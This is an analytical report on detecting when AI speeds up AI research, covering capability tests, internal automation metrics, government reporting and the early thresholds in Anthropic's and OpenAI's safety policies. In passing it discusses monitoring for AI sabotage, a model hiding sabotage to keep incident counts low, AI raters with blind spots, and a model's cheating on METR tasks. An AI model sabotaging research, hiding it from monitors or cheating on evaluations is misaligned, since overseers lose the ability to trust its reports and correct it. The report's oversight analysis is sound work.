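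Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, a score above 50% doesn't mean a model has better judgment than a researcher. The rise of 13 points is more informative, although with 129 cases each percentage could be off by eight or nine points through chance. A Claude model also did the judging. One advantage of the test is that models are still some way from a perfect score.

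METR's November tests also remain hard for models where the work depends on judgment. According to Faisal, models still fell short of people on open-ended tasks, and none met METR's standard on work that relies heavily on judgment. These tests can still distinguish between strong models, which the older ones can't. However, people or other models must grade the results, the tests contain few cases, and most have existed for only one or two generations of models. A company would need a longer record to know what score to worry about.

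### How much warning the tests gave

Anthropic is the only company where the tests can be compared with an acceleration that outsiders have examined. METR found that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express. If the company crossed the threshold, it may have done so after October 2025, since METR thinks that AI's part in the speed-up grew over time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July 2026 had already crossed its early warning threshold.

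The lead time depends heavily on which result counts as the early sign. If the training-code score grew at a steady rate between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, it passed 4x around June 2025.

| Sign | When a Claude model reached it | Compared with October 2025 | Compared with 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x on training code, worth 4 to 8 hours of human work | About June 2025 | 4 months before | 13 months before |
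| 40-hour mark in forecasting | February to April 2026, with Mythos Preview | 4 to 6 months after | 3 to 5 months before |
| 40-hour mark on the compiler | Not by April 2026 | At least 6 months after | At most 3 months before |

Models reached the easy mark first, but it was so far below a researcher's level that nobody would have halted a project over it. They reached the harder marks after capability scores had started to rise faster. Whether the tests gave any warning depends on what caused the early part of that rise. If AI did, models were speeding up research while still failing tests that were supposed to rule this out. If human discoveries did, as Anthropic maintained for Mythos Preview, the tests may have given a few months' warning of the part that AI caused.

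Even a reliable date would give only one interval, and there is reason to expect the next one to differ. The tests measure what a model can do alone, but the pace of progress also depends on how quickly staff learn to use the model, how much compute they have and which steps slow them down. A model that does one step of research instantly saves only the time that step took, so the same test score could accompany a large speed-up at one company and a small one at another.

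*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons of about six months would probably let AI companies do their internal research about twice as fast, and that models would reach those horizons in early 2028. But METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a working week. Six months is 26 times as long as a week, a gap of nearly five doublings, which would take about 17 months at the current rate. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons than the public ones, but probably not 26 times longer. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own time-horizon team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

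## Continuous measurement of research work inside companies

A company could measure its research while people and AI systems are doing it, instead of testing each model by itself. It already holds most of the raw data, such as the code that staff merge into the shared codebase, logs of their sessions with AI agents, and records of which jobs ran on which chips. It could turn these into monthly or even weekly figures without waiting for a new model.

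OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly data on chip use can reflect a change in research work. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers gave 17% more chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI could see this shift within days, whereas a capability score would have taken months to reflect it, if it did at all.

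### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Some concern speed, and others concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand the research and can correct it. The paper recommends that companies, governments and outside organisations focus on work they have relatively neglected, which the last column shows.

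| Metric | What it records | Feasibility | Neglected work, and who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests of research skill | AI scores on coding, experiments, replicating papers and choosing ideas | High | Companies: compare safety research with capabilities research |
| 2. Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Differences in results on the same research tasks | Moderate | Companies: make the same comparison |
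| 3. Staged sabotage | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Not listed |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How often models cheat, deceive or sabotage in tests | High | Not listed |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Not listed |
| 6. Staff surveys | Reported AI use and speed-up, by type of task | High | Companies: run them; outside groups: design them |
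| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | Companies and governments: collect; outside groups: design surveys |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, recorded by software | Moderate | Companies: collect; outside groups: write the software |
| 9. Defects in AI work | Share of AI-made outputs with faults, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Companies |
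| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Low to moderate | Companies and governments |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Companies; outside groups: estimate from public sources |
| 12. Use of compute | Division of chips among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Moderate to high | Companies and governments; outside groups: estimate |
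| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High | Companies and governments |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Companies |

Several of these metrics need to be read alongside a second one. If AI systems take over work from staff, the company spends more of its research budget on compute and less on salaries, so the capital share rises. But the capital share also rises when the company pays for a larger training run. How the company divides its compute can distinguish the two cases, because automation would increase internal AI use and the training run would not. Headcount is a poor early sign, since each researcher becomes more valuable while AI still needs people for some steps. A company could therefore keep hiring until shortly before it automated the last of those steps.

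Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics are lagging indicators, meaning they record automation that has already happened. This delay matters less for an acceleration threshold, because automation has to happen before it can improve a finished model. A monthly figure for automation could therefore still change months before the pace of progress does. Compute efficiency, however, measures progress itself, so it shares some of the delay of capability scores.

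The pace of research is hard to infer from changes in automation metrics. AI systems could do nearly every research task while one human activity, such as choosing research directions, still limited the overall pace. The metrics would then show extensive automation even though research had not accelerated. If AI took over that last activity, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

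### Code written by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily published some figures of this kind. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

AI's share of code cannot go above 100%, and it becomes hard to interpret long before it reaches that limit. Suppose people write as much code as they used to and AI adds the rest. If AI's share is 80%, total output is 5 times the old level. At 90% it is 10 times, at 95% it is 20 times and at 99% it is 100 times. An error of one percentage point in either direction hardly matters at 80%, but at 98% the true figure could be anywhere from 33 to 100 times the old output.

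Anthropic's statement that Claude writes "more than 80%" of the code is too vague to check against the eightfold rise in code per engineer. If Claude wrote 80%, engineers would be writing 1.6 times as much code themselves as before, which does not fit Anthropic's description of engineers who direct and review instead of typing. If Claude wrote 90%, they would be writing 0.8 times as much.

Neither figure translates directly into research progress. A post from Redwood Research put the productivity gain at probably less than 2x even when AI writes 90% of the code, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain. Long-winded or trivial code inflates both figures. Anthropic also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to write more than necessary.

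Even useful code may not help develop the next model. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened without AI. A measure of output would count the fixes as years of labour, although they mostly benefit customers.

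Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This estimate resembles the ninth metric on the list, but a company would need to know both the number of defects per month and the amount of code to tell whether it was producing more good work.

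### Work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that measures automation more directly, by grading the company's AI research and development by level of automation. At level AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes AL4 as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level supervision, and puts the share at 1% in March.

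Steady improvement could produce this jump, even though it looks like a sudden acceleration. Suppose Claude's ability to lead work rose at a constant rate and the share followed an S-shaped curve, as benchmark scores do. After going from 1% to 26% in five months, the share would reach 42%, 59%, 75%, 86% and 92% in the next five. The monthly gain would peak at about 17 points and then shrink to about 7, while Claude kept improving at the same rate. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the index follows such a curve. But a company that watched only the share could mistake the middle of the curve for an acceleration and the top for a slowdown.

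AI also changes the total amount of work a company does. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that AI's share of the work is a nearly useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. If staff complete 100 tasks a month and agents add 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, AI's share is 26%, yet the staff are doing as much as before. Whether research has sped up depends on how valuable those 35 tasks were.

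Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A rater that is consistently too generous to Claude would get the level wrong but roughly preserve the trend. If Anthropic switched to a more lenient rater partway through, the trend would be wrong too. The company could guard against this by having the newest rater regrade the old work. The same concern applies to its Claude Code success rates, because a Claude model judges whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

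These details matter if anyone attaches consequences to the share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, suggests that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. On the steady curve above, the share would cross 50% less than two months after reaching 26%. A stricter or looser definition of "leading" could shift that date by as much.

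### Agent time and human help at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

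Running time measures input, like hours in an office. An agent would halve the figure by doing the same work twice as fast, and raise it by repeating a failed experiment all night. OpenAI also reported that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company's compute grew a lot over that period.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. The agents did more of every activity in August than in January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision about what to research next takes far fewer tokens than a program, so AI could take over planning without planning's share of the tokens growing much.

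The number of requests for technical support may be a more reliable sign, because counting them doesn't require anyone to estimate a speed-up or a model to judge anyone's work. Researchers now post fewer of these requests on one of OpenAI's main internal help channels, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. One team has stopped holding its help sessions altogether. The drop in requests covers only one cause of delay, but it shows that people are spending less time waiting for help.

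OpenAI also found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Research produces many results that are hard to call a success or failure, so the remaining tasks may be easier than typical research.

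An intervention could be a one-line correction or a complete rescue, and researchers may intervene less because they have stopped watching rather than because the agents have improved. Defect counts can help distinguish these two causes. If interventions fall and careful reviewers find no more defects than before, the agents have probably improved, but if reviewers find more, staff are probably checking too little. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its activity figures do, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

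### Whether the measures moved before the pace

Anthropic's figures can be compared with October 2025, when METR found that the company's capability scores began to rise faster.

| Measure at Anthropic | What happened | Compared with October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Flat until 2024; about 2.5 times the old level in late 2025; 8 times by the second quarter of 2026 | Already rising |
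| Claude's share of code | Low single digits in early 2025; most of the code by late 2025 | Already rising |
| Success on the most open-ended tasks | About 26% in November 2025; 76% in May 2026 | Most of the rise came after |
| Work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August | Rose at least four months after |

The two code measures moved early, but they have the loosest connection to research progress, and nobody knew in 2025 what level of either would correspond to a doubled pace. The share of work that Claude leads is closer to what Anthropic's threshold describes, but it was still near zero four months after scores began rising faster. If AI caused some of that early rise, it did so by helping people who were still leading the work. A company looking for an early sign would therefore do better to track the shift from little AI help to a lot of it than to wait for Claude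 to lead the work.

The index could still have given warning of a later stage, since METR thinks AI's contribution to the speed-up grew over time. It is also clearly more timely than a capability score. Anthropic published the August figure within weeks, in September.

### What outside reviewers see

Outsiders can use these measures only if the company shares them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a case from early 2026. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It gave METR a private supplement containing some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, along with an internal review of the report and the questions from its staff survey. METR found the public summary of the monitoring generally consistent with what it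 had received, but did not disclose the results.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but did not think the published evidence established it. METR relied heavily on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of only 16 staff. On the key question, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months given modest improvements to its tools, the lowest probability respondents could choose was "below 50%". The survey's title also named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the company sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied more risk.

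METR recommended surveying more people, letting them give any percentage and using neutral wording. It also asked Anthropic to report leading indicators, such as its algorithmic efficiency over time and its spending on different research inputs. Both are similar to metrics on Chan and colleagues' list, and neither depends on staff judging their own productivity.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review. Because this was a pilot, it could also veto publication, though METR aims to allow only redactions in future agreements. Anthropic redacted nothing. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed a veto.

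The models under review were also no longer current by the time METR finished. METR started on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished versions on 27 April. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover, for nine weeks. METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic, which had much wider access, took 11 weeks. One-off reviews can examine the evidence closely, but a monthly figure would reach outsiders sooner.

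### Regular reports to governments

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's research centre CSET held in July 2025, describes increasingly automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". Governments would be less likely to be surprised if they regularly received data from the companies. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, and list AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and the capital share as promising metrics to report.

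Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standardised reports from companies, with copies for independent auditors. The reports would include how each company divides research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, which would help estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. They also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, and cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, as a model. They argue that existing reporting laws either cover internal research use poorly or do not specify which indicators to report. California's law, for example, requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

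OpenAI also wants the law to require companies, itself included, to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that companies may not do enough of this voluntarily, because a company that reports alone could help its competitors, attract regulation and damage its reputation. They suggest that the industry agree on common measurements, or that governments arrange for companies to share information. They also suggest that companies develop standard formats now in case they need to share the data later.

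The most serious objection to continuous measurement is that it could expose company secrets. Data on compute use would reveal how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them, and many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute behind their models in 2024. Chan and colleagues propose confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the average would rise by only 20%. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for each company, even if it published only the total.

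Some metrics cost much more than others. Companies already record research spending for budgets and taxes, and staff numbers for payroll, so these figures would cost them little. Trials that compare AI with skilled people are expensive, and tracking every defect or attempted sabotage takes new software and much engineering time. Recording researchers' time may mean watching their screens, which raises privacy concerns. A government could start with the figures that companies already hold, but those are the least useful for judging the quality of the research.

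Chan and colleagues expect AI tools to make some of the tracking much easier. That would also increase reliance on AI systems for evidence about AI systems. A model that tried to hide sabotage would keep the number of reported incidents down, and an AI rater could have the same blind spots as the model it rates. People cannot read everything at a company whose agents run for three times as long as its staff work, but they could grade a random sample. If 26% of the work was AI-led, 400 randomly chosen pieces would be enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points. Comparing people's grades with the AI's ratings of the same pieces would show how far to trust its ratings of the rest.

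Companies may also have reasons to skew the figures in either direction. High figures help sell AI agents and recruit staff, while low ones may keep regulators away. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect some of the data themselves, using the same procedure at every company. If an auditor drew the sample and chose the graders, a company would have less influence over the result, and the auditor would see only a few hundred pieces of work instead of the company's full records.

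## Thresholds set early on purpose

Monthly data on research work can give early warning of an acceleration, but a company still has to decide what level should make it act. If it waits for proof, it loses most of the warning time. It can instead set the trigger before the point it worries about by building in a safety margin, placing a lower threshold before the main one, or counting an acceleration it expects as well as one it has observed. Anthropic has tried all three since 2023.

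### A sixfold margin

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests designed to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous ability. This margin was meant to prevent a model from crossing the threshold unnoticed between two rounds of testing. The warning time it provides depends on how fast effective compute grows.

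| Growth of effective compute in a normal year | Time a 6x margin gives at the normal pace | At double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold, as in Anthropic's current example | 10 months | 5 months |
| 35-fold, Anthropic's 2025 estimate for 2018 to 2024 | 6 months | 3 months |

The gap between tests takes up much of this time. The first policy called for tests after every fourfold gain in effective compute, or after three months if that came sooner. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a test could therefore gain up to fourfold before the next one, leaving a 1.5-fold gain before the threshold. At double the 35-fold pace, that remaining gain takes three weeks.

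Anthropic dropped the margin in October 2024 because setting a test at the right level required predicting how a model with six times the effective compute would perform, and it concluded that the science of testing was too immature for that. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area of risk to establish the margin and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the danger minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. Informal forecasts replaced the margin, and if a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold gain until safeguards were ready.

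A margin is even harder to set for an acceleration threshold. More compute makes a model better at research tasks, but whether the model doubles the pace of research also depends on how staff use it and how much a compute shortage limits their experiments. Published estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling differ about sevenfold, so nobody can say how much effective compute separates a given model from the threshold.

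### A lower threshold first

Anthropic's first policy also had an early trigger based on autonomy, which automatically required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this trigger to a checkpoint that only prompted more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the ability called for those safeguards at the level it had first considered. It added a threshold for AI research at the same time and split that threshold in two in March 2025.

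By May 2025, a model on its way to automating research would have crossed three thresholds. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards. ASL-3 security should stop most attackers from stealing a model, and ASL-4 security should also stop states.

| Mark | Definition | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Does a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | Have ASL-3 security or be close to it; publish an update; start testing for the research thresholds |
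| AI R&D-4 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Have ASL-3 security; write a case explaining the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and how it has reduced them |
| AI R&D-5 | Causes "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Have at least ASL-4 security; probably write a similar case |

Anthropic estimated that between early 2018 and early 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added 2.8-fold and improvements made after the main training run added another 3-fold, which multiply to about 35-fold a year. Fitting two years of that growth into one would give 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000 for its highest threshold. The 3-fold figure was an informal estimate. If the true figure was 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it was 4, about 2,200-fold.

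The lower research threshold served as a warning, though not in the way Anthropic had planned. Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed it, but when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that ruling out a crossing was getting harder. In its update log, it wrote that doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." In November it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

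Anthropic's doubts about the entry-level threshold began a year before it declared its acceleration threshold met. Its precaution was also modest, since writing a report takes some staff time but doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

Two weeks after that report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for an entry-level researcher. Its threshold for automated research starts at replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers, or at doubling the pace of progress. Another threshold replaces part of the old one. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and it requires a strong argument that the systems won't do so. That argument can be simple at first, while the risk is "merely plausible."

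In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards, but it has not added any below the automated research threshold.

### Counting what a company expects

Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered a scale-up that the company "observed or projected", and the current one covers a doubling that it observes or expects. This wording mattered in November 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated 9 November and stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner reports that a day later Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

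If the threshold had counted only observed acceleration, the company would have had to wait for at least one more model. Even so, the declaration may have come late. Cotra concluded from METR's findings, published on 5 November, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The word "expect" allows an early declaration but doesn't require one. Anthropic has not published how likely a doubling must be, or how soon it must come, before the company counts as expecting it. A company that forecasts too little acceleration will also declare too late. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company whose forecasters shared that view would have had no reason to make a declaration.

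### Whether OpenAI's Critical level comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, published in May 2026, mainly argues that both signs of the Critical level appear too late to be useful. The first sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which already does research better than the best people. The second is a pace of progress five times that of 2024 for "several months", and progress accumulates while OpenAI waits to see whether that pace lasts.

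The critic reads "several months" as six and estimates that about three years' worth of progress would happen before the halt. At exactly five times the pace, the figure would be two and a half years.

| Time OpenAI waits at five times the pace | Progress at the 2024 rate | New model generations, at one every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | About 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6 or 7 |
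| 9 months | 45 months | About 10 |

If AI research is moving at five times its 2024 pace, a six-month wait allows as much progress as two and a half years did at the 2024 pace. The critic expects the pace to keep rising, and if it climbs from five to seven times during the wait, the total is three years.

The calculation also leaves out the time before the pace reaches five times the 2024 rate. If the pace rises steadily from the 2024 rate to that level over a year, that year brings three years of progress at the 2024 rate, and a six-month wait at the fivefold pace adds another two and a half. The pace would cross a threshold of double the 2024 rate three months into the same rise, after four and a half months' worth of progress. Even with a few months' delay for measurement, the company would have about a year longer to respond.

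The critic also argues that nobody can measure the fivefold pace, because OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor how to tell that two improvements are equivalent. The critic suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error, citing Epoch AI's estimate of how long algorithms for the main training run take to double in efficiency, which has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. But the ends of that interval differ by a factor of only 3.2, and even if the true figure were 14.3 months, a fivefold acceleration would cut it to 2.9 months, well below the interval. The complaint about definitions is stronger, because OpenAI could measure a fivefold change accurately and still disagree with outsiders about whether a new model counts as a generation.

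Another complaint was that self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card without testing by an outside organisation. METR has since assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against the Critical level, though it relied partly on scores from OpenAI.

### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The critic proposes instead that AI companies halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. A good researcher working without AI takes roughly two months to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The critic calls the number somewhat arbitrary and cares more about a concrete commitment made in advance. When a reader replied that companies should stop now, the critic agreed in principle but thought a future threshold would be easier to get accepted.

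The post estimates that the world has roughly two years to prepare if horizons double every 3.5 months. METR measures horizons in working time, and two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. To reach that from the 16 hours METR could confirm for Mythos Preview in May, the horizon would have to double about four and a half times, which would take about 16 months. The two-year figure fits only if two months means 1,460 hours, including nights and weekends. Anyone adopting the threshold would have to specify which kind of month it uses, because the choice shifts the halt by about seven months.

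Measurement is a bigger problem. METR's earlier tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours, and its newer ones reach about a working week. To test whether a model succeeds half the time at 350 hours, METR would need some tasks shorter than that and some longer. Hiring three people to do each of ten such tasks would take about five person-years of work and at least two months. METR could instead estimate how long the tasks take people, as it has for most of its long tasks, but those estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more.

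METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, the model was about 17 months from the proposed line on the lower figure and at most about six weeks from it on the higher one. The body that decides whether a model has crossed the line would need to decide how to count cheating before it saw the result.

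Even with perfect measurement, models would not have crossed the threshold before the acceleration at Anthropic, since the best public models will take about 11 more months to reach it at the current rate. The proposal would still probably trigger sooner than OpenAI's lagging indicator. A lower threshold, set at a task length that METR can measure now, would be more useful as a warning, but it would need a milder response because a halt would be harder to justify at that level.

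### When to act under doubt

Since none of these triggers gives certainty, a company has to decide how much doubt it will tolerate. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that AI has doubled its pace of progress. If it introduces safeguards and the pace has not doubled, it pays a needless cost, C_early. If it waits and the pace has doubled, it pays for being late, C_late. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_early and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_late. Acting is cheaper when

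p × C_late > (1 − p) × C_early

which rearranges to

p > C_early ÷ (C_early + C_late)

If acting late is nine times as bad as acting needlessly, the company should act once p exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should act once p exceeds 50%. Waiting until p reaches 95% makes sense only if the company thinks a needless safeguard is 19 times as bad as a late one.

The choice of cut-off greatly affects how soon an acceleration is detected. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and its capability score normally rises by 2.5 points per release, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The company starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the pace has just doubled. If it has, and each new model gains the 5 points expected on average at that pace, each release multiplies the odds of a doubling by about four.

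| Releases since the change | Months | Probability that the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 46% |
| 3 | 6 | 77% |
| 4 | 8 | 93% |
| 5 | 10 | 98% |

The company acts after two months if its cut-off is 10%, after six if it is 50%, and after ten if it is 95%. The eight months between the earliest and latest dates bring as much progress as 16 months at the old rate.

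The same evidence can therefore justify opposite decisions. In November, METR put Anthropic's slope ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. Treating that interval as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. A company with a 10% cut-off would have acted well before then, while one that took "expect" to mean "more likely than not" would still be waiting if it had no other evidence.

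Nobody has published estimates of the two costs, so the formula can't determine what a company should do. It does show that a single threshold for all safeguards makes little sense, because their costs differ so much. A sabotage report that costs a hundredth of the harm it could prevent is worth writing once the probability reaches about 1%, while a halt to development that costs as much as the harm it prevents is worth it only once the probability reaches 50%. Anthropic's idea of earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards fits this reasoning, and so does its decision to write sabotage reports while it still believed its models were below the threshold.

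A company also doesn't bear all the harm of acting too late. Suppose acting too late does nine times as much harm as acting too early, but two-thirds of the harm from lateness falls on other people. A company that counts only its own losses would use a ratio of three to one and wait until the probability reaches 25% instead of 10%. This is a reason to let an outside body set the cut-off even if the company is honest.

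Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. It expected that it might do this for "a substantial period" while models were not demonstrably close. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic determines that it is, so doubt alone is no longer enough. In April 2026, Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Under the 2025 policy, the question would have been whether Anthropic could rule out a crossing.

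When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August 2026, it had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level for cyberattacks. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet that level. Doubt about an acceleration in AI research would last much longer, because a company can test a finished model's hacking skills in weeks but needs several new models to confirm a change of pace.

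### False alarms

Early triggers produce more false alarms. In the example above, if the pace had not changed, chance alone would push the probability over 10% after about one release in ten. Because a doubling was unlikely beforehand, about three-quarters of the alarms set off by the first release would be false. A one-off breakthrough would also set off an alarm. After several false alarms, staff may stop taking the trigger seriously, and managers may raise the cut-off just before a real acceleration.

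Many false alarms about acceleration would only be early. If AI keeps getting better at research, a company that prepares a year too soon only pays earlier for safeguards it would need anyway. That argument works for better security and more complete logs of research work. It works less well for a halt, because the company can't recover the lost time, or for safeguards with running costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs, which the company would pay for as long as the monitoring ran.

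### Competitors

A company that slows down alone may let its rivals overtake it. Anthropic gave this as the reason for its February 2026 rewrite. It wrote that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the leading edge. It therefore separated what it will do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

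Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework would let it release a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. Under the new framework, it must meet several conditions, including publicly admitting the change and staying more protective than the rival. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

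This is a good argument against a response that would slow one company down a lot, but a much weaker one against an early trigger, because a company can react to an early trigger with measures that hardly slow it down, such as keeping better records or inviting an outside review. An early warning at one company would also help other companies and governments decide whether everyone should slow down together. For that, companies would need thresholds that mean the same thing, which they don't have now.

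### Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

An early threshold also gives a company more chances to change its mind before it reaches the main one. Most of Anthropic's changes have moved its triggers later.

| Date | Change | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sixfold margin dropped | Later |
| October 2024 | Self-copying becomes a checkpoint | Later |
| October 2024 | Threshold for AI research added | Earlier |
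| February 2026 | Entry-level researcher threshold dropped | Later |
| April 2026 | "Doubling" means capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Later than on the productivity reading |
| July 2026 | AI gains that only offset a slowdown from other causes do not count | Later |

Several of these changes came shortly before they would have mattered. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after acknowledging how hard it was to rule out. The April clarification took effect five days before the Mythos Preview system card, in which staff estimated that the model made them four times as productive. Under the productivity reading, that estimate alone would have suggested that the model had crossed the threshold. The July revision took effect a week before the date of the models that METR thought had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

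The baseline also changed. Version 3.0 compared progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024, whereas version 3.4 uses the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. On Epoch AI's index, twice the pace from before April 2024 is about 17 points a year, which the industry had nearly reached by 2025, while twice the pace since April 2024 is about 31. This comparison is loose because Epoch's data start in late 2021, but it suggests that the choice of baseline matters as much as the requirement that the pace double.

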